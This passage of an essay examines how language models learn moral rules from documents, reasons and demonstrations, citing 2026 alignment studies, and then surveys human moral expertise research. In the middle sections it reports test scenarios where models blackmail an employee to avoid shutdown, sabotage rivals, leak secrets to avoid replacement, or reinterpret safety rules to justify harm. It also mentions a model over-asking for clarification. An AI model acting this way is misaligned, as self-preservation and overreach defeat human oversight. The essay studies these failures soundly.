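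Their networks were also older and much smaller than today's language models, which are nearly all transformers, a type of network that can relate every part of a text to earlier parts. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022), Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues asked whether it matters if a transformer learns its examples in training, which changes the weights of its connections, or finds them in its prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

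Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial items with two features, only one of which determined the label. They left one combination of features out of the examples and then tested the transformers on it. When a transformer had learned the examples in training, it followed the rule completely, ignoring the irrelevant feature. When similar examples appeared in the prompt instead, it behaved like a pure exemplar learner, splitting its answers evenly between the two labels.

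Chan and colleagues found a different pattern in language models, which they gave prompts that paired colours and shapes with nonsense labels. A model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule, while one with 1 billion relied almost entirely on exemplars. The researchers suspected that the larger model had learned to do this from language, which has many rule-like patterns. In support of this, a small transformer also followed rules in its prompt after they trained it on problems that required them.

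The result for training is in tension with Dasgupta's. Both groups trained networks on examples, but Chan's networks learned rules while Dasgupta's relied on exemplars. The networks had different designs, and Chan's artificial features were equally easy to learn, unlike sentiment and the word "film". But Dasgupta's face networks relied on exemplars even after the researchers accounted for how easy the features were to learn, so ease of learning can't be the whole explanation.

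*Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) reports something closer to the reverse of Chan's result. The networks had to learn where coloured animals belonged on a grid, where the colour gave one coordinate and the animal gave the other. A network that learned the examples by changing its weights memorised them and failed on new combinations, such as a blue alligator. A network previously trained on many rule-governed tasks could work out new combinations from examples in its prompt, and so could existing language models.

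So it would be rash to say that training produces rules and prompting produces exemplars, or the reverse. The two groups agree that a network's earlier training affects how it uses the examples in its prompt, and that practice with rules makes this use more rule-like. A language model's training data includes many moral rules and arguments about when they apply. The model may therefore infer a rule from a few moral examples, where a network without that training would only match new cases to similar examples.

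When these researchers call a network rule-based, they mean only that its answers fit a rule, as the dog's growling does. A model whose answers fit "deceiving is wrong" need not contain anything that works like that sentence, and it may not be able to state or reconsider the rule.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined when a small transformer learns a general method and when it memorises. They trained it on strings of symbols from a set of random sources, each with its own probabilities for which symbol follows which. A transformer that has memorised the sources can identify which one produced a string and use its stored probabilities, but this fails with a new source. A transformer that has learned the general method predicts the next symbol from what has usually followed the current one earlier in the string, which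 works for any source.

The transformer memorised when there were few sources, and learned and kept the general method when there were many. With an intermediate number, it learned the general method first, then switched to memorising, which fitted the training data better. Gibson and colleagues traced the two strategies to different circuits. They attribute the first threshold, above which the general method appears, to a race between these circuits. They suggest that the second, above which it lasts, is the point where there are too many sources for the network to store.

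Strings of random symbols are very different from moral cases, and memorising a source isn't quite the same as storing an exemplar. But if something similar happens when a model learns from demonstrations covering a moderate variety of situations, the model might handle an unfamiliar situation well halfway through training and badly at the end, even as its training scores kept improving. A developer could check for this by testing the model on unfamiliar cases throughout training.

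## Models trained on rules, reasons or examples

In 2026 several groups trained language models on rules, reasons or examples of good conduct, and then tested them in situations unlike their training. Most of the tests gave a model the chance to do something plainly wrong. In one, a model that handles a company's email finds messages showing that an employee is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Models that blackmail him often seem to register that this is blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that wrote that this "could be considered blackmail" and then argued that its goal was too important to abandon. The experiments therefore mainly test what a model does with a moral feature it has already registered.

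In 2023, Anthropic researchers tested whether a model could learn to behave well from a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", if another model used that principle to judge its answers. The largest models generalised from it and expressed no interest in gaining power, but more detailed principles gave better control over specific harms. The trained models learned from the judgments and not from the principle itself, whereas in most of the newer experiments the text that the model learns from contains the rules and reasons.

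### Refusals with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic used three tests that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first tried to reduce misconduct by having Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios like the tests, then training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. The average rate of misconduct fell from 22% to 15%, a surprisingly small drop given that every transcript showed the right behaviour in a similar situation.

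Next, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its answers, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training. The new answers avoided the wrong act and also discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%.

Two of the transcripts illustrate the difference. In the first, written without extra instructions, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It discusses the rival's poor safety record and its own goals at length, then declines in a sentence or two because sabotage would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks. In the other, written with the instructions, an AI in a similar position notes that changing the performance data would be falsifying records. It agrees that the comparison with its rival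 is unfair and plans to object through the proper channels.

A model could learn different lessons from a bare refusal. The first transcript could teach it that sabotage is wrong, or only that sabotage is too risky when there are boats to repair. The second transcript makes the wrong lesson less likely, but it also differs in other ways, since its AI finds a legitimate way to pursue its complaint. The extra instructions may have made the answers longer, clearer or more sensible as well as more principled. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the improvement. They report no comparison of answers with and without reasons that keeps length and quality equal.

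They then used conversations in which the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold. It asks what went wrong in 2019, when an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting the system act alone only where its actions are easy to reverse.

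Training on 3 million tokens of such advice (a token is a word or part of one) reduced misconduct as much as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios like the tests, which had reduced it to about 1%. In the advice conversations, the AI only talks to a user, whereas in the tests it uses tools and faces the temptation itself. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

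Still, in both the advice conversations and the tests, somebody could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or escaping oversight. The researchers intended this similarity. When they had Claude design the conversations, they told it they were worried about models taking extreme action to advance their own interests. In an exemplar model, this training would work if the learner gave a large attention weight to escaping oversight and a small one to who was tempted and whether tools were present. Claude seems to have generalised roughly like that. We can't conclude that advice about other kinds of difficult situation, such as whether to tell a friend that her husband is unfaithful, would have worked as well.

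Kutasov and colleagues also repeated the training, leaving out certain steps in preparing the data. Without the step that improved the users' messages, misconduct rose to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, misconduct rose to 19%. So training on advice did almost nothing unless the answers had been improved.

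The researchers conclude that reasons matter more than actions. This is plausible, but rewriting an answer can change its advice, tone and thoroughness as well as its reasons. A better test would keep the recommendation and length the same, and add reasons to half of the answers and practical detail to the other half.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested only a few scenarios and worked mostly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and other companies may get different results. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

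### Documents before demonstrations

Kutasov and colleagues also midtrained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, then trained them on ordinary chat examples. The midtraining reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the researchers hadn't aimed the stories at blackmail and the constitution doesn't mention the test scenarios.

They think an inadequately trained model treats such a scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it wasn't a hard test of whether the benefit lasts.

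In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) asked whether documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations. They wrote two specifications that called for the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on documents about the first specification and another on documents about the second, then trained both on the same conversations about cheese.

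The first model's answers came to favor more affordable things in areas like art, transport and fashion. The second model's answers became more pro-American on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values more weakly. So the same examples can teach different values, depending on the reasons given for them in the documents the model trained on first.

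Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and got less consistent results. They pointed out that documents in praise of American things may make a model more pro-American by themselves, whatever it later learns about cheese. To find out whether the cheese conversations add anything to this, they calculated

(both − cheese only) − (documents only − neither)

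where each term is how strongly a model trained in that way expresses the value. If the documents raise the score by 20 points with the cheese conversations and by 20 points without them, the result is zero. Six models and two values gave twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Their Llama model showed the effect for American values but not for affordability. They ran each kind of training once and had to reconstruct parts of the method, so some of the inconsistency may be noise.

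A second experiment by Li and colleagues has held up better. They wrote a specification about self-preservation, which explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge shouldn't trust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two open models on documents about the specification, then on simple conversations in which an assistant followed it. The tests put the models in charge of a company's email, which showed that they might be replaced and could prevent it by leaking secrets or endangering an employee.

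Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on demonstrations alone, even with written-out reasoning about the specification, reduced it only to 48% and 14%, respectively. Baines and colleagues tested the trained models that Li's group had released and measured 3% and 11%, close to the original figures.

Qwen2.5 also needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to do equally well if it had been trained on the documents. But enough good demonstrations could replace the documents, at least on this test. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 up to 80,000 demonstrations with written-out reasoning, it did about as well without the documents, with almost no misconduct either way.

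### Reasons compared with more rules

Li and colleagues then compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules and the behaviour they required. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. The researchers trained models on each specification with equal amounts of documents and demonstrations.

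Both additions reduced misconduct compared with the rules alone. Li and colleagues also counted how often a model engaged in what they call policy misuse, which means reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

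The two longer specifications were the same length, so length can't explain why reasons did better than subrules. This comparison is therefore more informative than the one between refusals with and without reasons. On Qwen3, though, the difference was only 2 percentage points. The result may also depend on how well the researchers wrote the reasons and the subrules. The two also overlap, because a model can learn something about when the rule applies from an explanation of why fear of replacement distorts judgement, which is partly the purpose of a subrule.

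The result gives some support to both companies' approaches. Reasons helped most against policy misuse, as Anthropic would have expected. But the models also behaved better with more detailed rules than with bare ones, and detailed rules play a larger part in OpenAI's specification.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much less benefit from reasons. They trained a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI on three versions of the same five rules. One gave no reason, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to America. Which version they used made little difference, before or after further training that rewarded breaking the rules.

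They trained only one model, once on each version, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Their reasons were also peculiar. In the third version, the reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. A model could accept this without learning anything about what counts as harm. Li's specification, by contrast, discussed the temptations that appeared in the tests. Perhaps a reason helps only if it identifies what makes the action right or wrong, but neither study tested this directly.

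### Why other groups found less

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reported largely negative results. OpenAI used a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. It trained one copy on about 230,000 documents in which AIs made good choices, another on as many in which they made bad ones, and a third on neither set. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

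On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the copy that had read about good choices behaved about as well as the one that had read about bad choices, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. On agentic tasks, the three copies had similar average scores.

Surprisingly, training on stories about misbehaving AIs improved the model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests, as a possible explanation, that both sets of documents made questions of alignment more salient to the model. If so, drawing attention to a kind of choice mattered more than how the AI in the story chose. People may learn this way too. The dinner host, for example, could learn what to look for from a story about somebody else's blunder.

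Several differences might explain why Anthropic's researchers had more success. OpenAI's models never saw demonstrations of good conduct after the documents, and Li and colleagues found that documents alone worked much less well than documents with demonstrations. This probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it, because Kutasov's documents reduced blackmail when followed only by ordinary chat training.

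The content of the documents may also matter. OpenAI's documents were about fictional AIs in particular predicaments, though they did explain why the AI had rejected the alternative. Many of the documents in the Anthropic studies described the model's own specification. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that documents attributing compassion for animals to AI assistants made a model more compassionate than documents that only recommended it. A model may be more likely to act on a value it has learned to associate with assistants like itself.

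Later training can also weaken the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one model on documents about animal welfare and another on questions with compassionate answers. The first scored 77% on a test of compassion towards animals and the second 40%. After both were trained on 5,000 unrelated examples, each scored about 52%. The comparison was uneven, as they acknowledge, because the first model learned from 5.12 million tokens of relevant text and the second from 0.19 million. The second model's score also rose during the unrelated training, so the test probably measures skill at answering questions as well as compassion.

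Baines and colleagues found the same result as the cheese experiment in a larger model, using a fictional world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One version of the model was trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter, which ranks crews by criteria such as how little work they have had that year. Another was trained on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. Both versions were then trained on cases in which the two methods picked the same crew. In cases where the methods disagreed, each version followed the method from its documents about 90% of the time.

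In a different model, reinforcement learning replaced the demonstrations and rewarded the correct choice in the same ambiguous cases. The charter documents raised the rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points when demonstrations came next, but by only 8 when reinforcement learning came next and the model answered without written-out reasoning. OpenAI's models also went through a lot of reinforcement learning, which may have had a similar effect.

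The choice of tests may also explain some of the disagreement. On OpenAI's own version of the blackmail test, the model that had read about good choices did behave better than the one that had read about bad choices. The Anthropic researchers relied heavily on such tests. Documents about well-behaved AIs may help most when a model faces the sort of dilemma AIs face in fiction, and much less when it has to admit that it couldn't solve a coding problem.

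Google DeepMind had more success with Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026. Its researchers wrote a short list of good traits, then trained the model first on documents describing a Gemini with those traits and then on conversations that displayed them. They tested the model in four very different settings, including one where it played a therapist whose client kept pressing it to confirm his delusions.

The conversations improved behaviour in all four tests, and the documents did in most. Google DeepMind had modelled its conversations partly on Anthropic's advice data, and also had a model rewrite each answer, so this is some confirmation from another company that training on advice can improve a model's conduct in different kinds of situation. The documents were much harder to get right, and the researchers spent weeks on them before seeing any benefit. Their early models could list the traits but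 didn't reliably display them. The list that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against one another and when not to follow them. Google DeepMind suspects that these explanations helped but didn't test them separately.

### Rules that nobody demonstrated

If moral competence rests on rules, a stated rule should guide a learner even in cases unlike any example it has met. Testing this requires a rule that the model has read about but never seen followed in its demonstrations. Baines and colleagues did this with their seven-clause charter by covering all seven clauses in the documents but only five in the demonstrations.

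The models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents. For the two clauses that were not demonstrated, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in the larger model and from 26% to 37% in the smaller one. Stating a rule therefore helped, as the prediction requires, but the models still chose wrongly about half the time or more. Hill valued rules because they let people rely on one another, and people could not rely on a model that errs this often.

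Even this improvement came partly from examples. Many of the documents contained worked cases in which a clerk applied the rule. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases for the two clauses with an equal amount of general description, the benefit shrank. This matters for the other studies too, because most specifications and documents mix rules with illustrations. Li and colleagues suggest that their subrules may have helped partly by serving as extra examples.

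Models can also stop following a rule they still endorse. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous demonstrations with cases in which the clerk chose a cheaper crew against the charter. With this change, the model that had read about the charter followed it 13% of the time, down from 90%. It still explained and endorsed the charter in conversation about as well as before.

It makes sense that 2% of the demonstrations could undo so much training, because the other 98% fit both methods equally well and so gave no reason to prefer the charter. Anyone trying to work out from the demonstrations what the clerks were doing would have to rely on the 164 informative ones. In a repetition of Li's experiment, where the remaining demonstrations clearly showed good conduct, the documents gave some protection. With 2% of the demonstrations showing misconduct, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 31% of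 the time if it had read the documents and 65% if it hadn't.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, compared a general description with worked answers more directly. They wanted models to have a specific degree of risk aversion, valuing a gain of x dollars at −e^(−0.01x). A 50% chance of $100 is then worth about as much as a certain $38, so the model should take a certain $40 instead. It should still prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5.

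The researchers put a written description of this character in a model's prompt and trained a second copy to answer open-ended questions as the first one would. They trained other copies on worked answers to multiple-choice gambles, in the same format as the main test. They then changed the format, for example by describing the chances in words or having the model act through a tool.

On the two Qwen models, the best version trained on a description made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time in the changed formats, while the versions trained on worked answers did so 46% to 57% of the time. On the two Gemma models, worked answers did as well or better. The figures for descriptions come from the best of twelve versions, which biases the comparison in their favor. When the researchers removed the list of options and let the models divide up a budget freely, those trained on worked answers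 often followed the template from their training and put the whole budget on the gamble.

Descriptions worded as statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than procedures beginning "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". Adding worked examples usually made no difference or made the results worse. This favours teaching a general disposition over teaching instructions for particular situations. But attitudes to risk aren't moral values, and Dhoot and colleagues gave the models an exact formula, which nobody can supply for kindness.

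### Narrow examples and varied ones

If models learn as the size principle describes, examples from a narrow range should teach a narrow rule unless something else sets the rule's scope. The cheese experiment is evidence that documents can set it, since they determined how far a preference about cheese extended in the models where the experiment worked. Explaining examples has a similar effect on people.

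The evidence for the first half is mixed. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, and it hardly ever blackmailed. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained on those scenarios. The two models differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The models that fell back on a template when Dhoot and colleagues took away their options are a clearer example of narrow learning.

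On the other hand, the advice conversations and Li's simple chats were narrow in that none of them showed an AI acting on its own, yet both changed how models acted on their own. Whether examples are narrow depends on which features the learner treats as important. Claude had apparently learned, probably in pretraining, that advising someone not to escape oversight is closely related to not escaping it oneself.

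The size principle also predicted that more examples of the same kind could make matters worse. Li's results count against this, since increasing the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000 generally reduced misconduct in the very different email tests. But Baines and colleagues found the opposite with a fictional programming language called Python 4. Their documents described eight unusual rules, and their demonstrations used four of them. Before the demonstrations, the largest model applied the other four rules in about 75% of the tasks that called for them. This fell to 68% after a small set of demonstrations and to 50% after a larger set.

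A learner could reasonably have inferred that rules which never appear in the examples no longer apply, or it could have forgotten them. Either way, a developer who demonstrates only the most common rules in a specification may weaken the rest.

If moral competence is mainly seeing what matters, varied cases should prepare a learner better than a longer list of rules. None of these studies compared the two directly. Li's subrules show that a longer list can help, so the prediction can't be that extra rules are useless.

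There is modest evidence that variety helps. Kutasov and colleagues added more varied instructions and tool descriptions to some of the harmful requests they had been using for reinforcement learning. The model never needed the tools, but it improved somewhat faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Because the requests stayed the same, this is evidence for varying the setting of moral cases but not for varying the moral problems in them.

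Varied examples also have to include cases where the lesson doesn't apply. Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was sensible by itself, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The researchers think that too many examples of the form "if X, then Y" will teach a model to always do Y. A shopping agent trained only on orders it should question would probably question every order, even routine ones for bread and milk.

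## Does moral learning in one area carry over to others?

A nurse may see at once that a patient is too frightened to ask a question, then go home and miss that her son is too frightened to go to school. Her work may have taught her to notice fear in anyone, or only in patients. The same question applies to language models. Training Claude on advice to users changed how it acted when it had tools and a motive to misbehave, but some other models hardly applied what they had learned once the format changed. Psychologists have studied this question in people for about a century, and much of what they have found is discouraging.

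### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman became known for documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders whose intuitions were often excellent. The two psychologists spent several years working out where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. Something in the situation calls up information from memory that supplies the answer.

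They argue that such an intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough that observable signs reliably indicate what is happening or about to happen, and the person must have had a chance to learn these signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions fairly well. Stock pickers fail the first, because if anyone could predict a share's future from public information, the price would already reflect it.

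In one of their examples, nurses who cared for newborns could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse with years of experience on an adult ward might have taken them as evidence against infection.

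Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor whose guesses about which patients were about to develop typhoid kept coming true. He checked his guesses by feeling the patients' tongues, and he infected them because he didn't wash his hands between patients.

The doctor was presumably very sure of himself, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. This matters most at the limits of a person's skill. An auditor may be expert at checking unpaid bills and much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think most professional expertise is uneven in this way, and that neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell which tasks fall outside it.

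They don't discuss morality, but parts of moral life seem to meet their conditions. A toddler who snatches a toy immediately hears the other child howl. Adults can usually hear tension or tiredness in a familiar voice, even over the phone. So a person's sense that she has just hurt a friend's feelings is probably worth trusting. She has much less reason to trust her sense of how her shopping affects farm workers abroad, because she never hears from them.

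A bigger difficulty is that many moral questions have no equivalent of the blood test. Someone who lies to spare a friend may find out whether the friend was relieved, but not whether the lie was justified. Mostly he learns whether other people approve, and, as Greene pointed out, feedback helps only if it reflects the right values. A slave-owner's neighbours would have given him prompt, clear feedback on how he treated his slaves, but it would have reflected the wrong values. People can also bring about what they predict, as the typhoid doctor did. If a manager suspects that a new employee is lazy and gives him only dull work, he may lose interest, and she may then conclude that she is a good judge of people.

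### Can people train to be moral experts?

Darcia Narvaez and Daniel Lapsley are more hopeful. Like the Dreyfus brothers, they think moral skill develops as other skills do, from slow effort towards quick perception. In *The Psychological Foundations of Everyday Morality and Moral Expertise* (2005), they divide moral skill into sensitivity, judgement, motivation and action. They expect an expert in sensitivity to read a situation faster and more accurately than a novice, and to see sooner what part she might play.

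Narvaez and Lapsley want schools to teach morality the way experts in other fields learn. By their account, those experts learn in surroundings that reward what works, study explicit theory while they practise, and practise for a very long time, by one estimate ten thousand hours. Narvaez and Lapsley list seven skills under each of four headings and say that children need this kind of training for every skill they study. This suggests that they don't expect practice in one skill to be enough to develop the others.

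They also describe how a moral lesson might carry over from one area to another. On their view, a person has a moral character to the extent that moral ideas come readily to her mind. If honesty always comes readily to mind, she may think of it when she fills in a tax form as well as when she talks to her husband. They suggest that posting the word "honesty" on a classroom wall might help a little by keeping the idea accessible. This is a reasonable account of how moral salience could extend across a whole life, but it is a proposal based on research into other kinds of expertise. It needs evidence that people who train this way notice more moral issues outside the classroom.

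### Philosophers and the order of the cases

Professional ethicists are an obvious group to study, since they know a lot of theory and have spent years thinking about hard cases. When experiments showed that irrelevant details sway ordinary people's moral judgments, some philosophers replied that trained philosophers would do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the expertise defence and says it is fairly easy to test.

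In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order in which philosophers and other people read pairs of dilemmas, including the trolley cases. The order affected philosophers' judgments as much as other people's. In a later post, Schwitzgebel (2015) reports that 73% of philosophers rated pushing a man into the trolley's path and flipping the switch as equally good or bad when they read about the push first, compared with 54% when they read about the switch first.

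The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who read about the pushing first, 46% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who read about the switch first. They seemed to choose a principle that fit their verdicts, which the order had influenced.

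Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tried to remove the effect in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider how they would respond to other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Order also affected philosophers who said they were experts on the trolley problem or had held a stable opinion about it. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases alike when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second.

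Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people in danger and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the first such question described how many people would "die", compared with 32% when it described how many would "be saved", although the two versions described equivalent outcomes. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

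The effect on principles did not reappear. This time, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect when they read the switch case first, and 62% when they read it second. So there is good evidence that philosophers' verdicts on these cases are unstable, but much weaker evidence that the instability spreads to their principles.

Regina Rini finds the results puzzling. If someone asked Peter Singer whether it is consistent to save a drowning child but give nothing to the distant poor, he would simply repeat the answer he has given for decades. Philosophers who know the trolley problem should likewise remember what they think, whatever order the cases come in. Rini suspects that many of those whose answers changed with the order had never settled on one, which does little harm if they know this and don't build theories on their answers. Schwitzgebel replies that the order also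 affected philosophers who reported stable opinions. Rini doubts that a questionnaire can show whose opinions are stable, since few professionals like to call their own unstable. Both may be partly right, and Schwitzgebel guesses that people who have published several articles on trolleys would hold steady.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions offer an explanation, though neither they nor Schwitzgebel and Cushman propose it. Colleagues quickly tell a philosopher when she makes a bad argument, but nobody can show her that her verdict on the footbridge case was wrong. She should therefore become good at arguments without becoming much better at verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite some evidence that philosophers do become good at arguments. In earlier studies, philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than comparison groups did, and philosophers did better on simple maths problems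 that tempt people into a wrong answer.

### Ethicists' conduct

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, tested whether skill at ethical argument improves behaviour by comparing ethicists with other philosophers. They combined 17 measures, such as whether the philosophers voted, answered students' emails, called their mothers, paid conference fees and left coffee cups behind. Ethicists broke the relevant norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations and other philosophers in 21.1% of 9,568. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 against them.

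Some results favored ethicists and others did not. Ethicists answered 62% of emails that appeared to come from students, against 59% for other philosophers, a difference that could easily be chance. Among books that were off the shelf at leading university libraries, 8.5% of ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books. This is weak evidence about ethicists, since nobody knows who took the books.

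These are small matters, and Schwitzgebel and Rust admit they chose measures that were easy to count. They didn't examine whether ethicists speak more gently to their children or stand up better to a bad regime. They also compared different groups rather than the same people before and after studying ethics, so they can't rule out that ethics attracts people who would otherwise have behaved a little worse than average. But if years of moral reflection made people much better in general, some sign of it should have appeared in the 17 measures.

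When ethicists differ from other professors, it tends to be on subjects that ethicists write about. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. Sixty percent of the ethicists considered regularly eating the meat of mammals morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. What the ethicists ate hardly matched this view, as 37% said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. However, 27% of the ethicists said they never ate it, a higher share than in either other group.

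Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) describes a later survey of 417 German-speaking professors, which used similar questions. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues. Vegetarianism was the exception, as ethicists had stricter views about meat and reported eating less of it. Something similar may have happened at philosophy conferences, where 3% of people at sessions on environmental ethics left rubbish behind, compared with 12% at other sessions. Only 67 people attended the environmental sessions, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, both results suggest that thinking hard about a subject can change how people behave on that subject, though perhaps not on many others.

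### Honest in one test, dishonest in the next

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody would find out. A child who copied answers in class might be honest in a game or with money, so the children didn't divide into honest and dishonest ones as Hartshorne and May had expected. The average correlation between one kind of honest behaviour and another was about 0.23. If half the children cheat on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.23 means that a child who cheated on the first has about a 62% chance of cheating on the second, compared with 38% for a child who didn't.

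The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used findings like this to argue against the ancient idea that people have virtues such as honesty and compassion. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, describes an experiment in which a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Fourteen of the 16 people who had found a dime in the coin return helped her, compared with one of the 25 who hadn't. Doris concludes that most people lack compassion as a general trait and instead have "local" traits, such as being helpful after a bit of luck. On his view, a person may reliably show one trait in one situation and its opposite in another that looks much the same.

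The dime study is weak evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) notes problems with replicating its result, though other studies have also found that good moods make people more helpful. In another experiment, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% helped, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Findings from outside the laboratory are more encouraging. Researchers who watched 219 security recordings of aggression in public places saw at least one bystander intervene in 91% of them, although on average about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than 4 intervened.

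Defenders of character most often reply that virtue is rare. Aristotle thought so too, and an ideal can be a good one even if few people reach it. This protects the ideal but concedes most of what Doris says about ordinary people. Another answer, which psychologists such as Seymour Epstein have defended, is that a single act is a poor measure of anyone. If two tests correlate at r, the average of k tests should correlate with the average of k other tests at

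kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.23 and ten tests on each side, this is 2.3 / 3.07, or about 0.75. So even with a correlation low enough to make honesty seem unreal, a child's average over ten tests would predict her average over ten more quite well, provided the tests are comparable. Honesty can therefore be a real tendency even though a child's honesty on Monday is a poor guide to what she will do on Tuesday.

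A third reply comes from philosophers like McDowell, who think virtue is primarily a way of seeing. On this view, a compassionate person might see that someone needs help but, under pressure, fail to give it. Doris imagines the epitaph: "his ethical perceptions were unfailingly admirable, although he behaved only averagely." He also doubts that moral perception is so reliable. In one well-known study, students at a theological college were less likely to help a stranger when they were in a hurry. They may have seen that he needed help and hurried past, or the hurry may have kept them from seeing it. In the second case, moral perception varies with the situation, as conduct does.

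This suggests that moral skill applies mostly in situations like those where a person practised it. Kahneman and Klein make this claim about professional skill, and Doris makes it about traits, but applying it to language models is an inference. If it holds for them, a model that learns from demonstrations to be honest with customers about refunds should become more honest about refunds and perhaps about prices, but not much more honest when it reports on its own work. The size principle predicts the same. The prediction would be wrong if training on one narrow kind of act changed a model's behaviour everywhere.

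### Insecure code and unrelated questions

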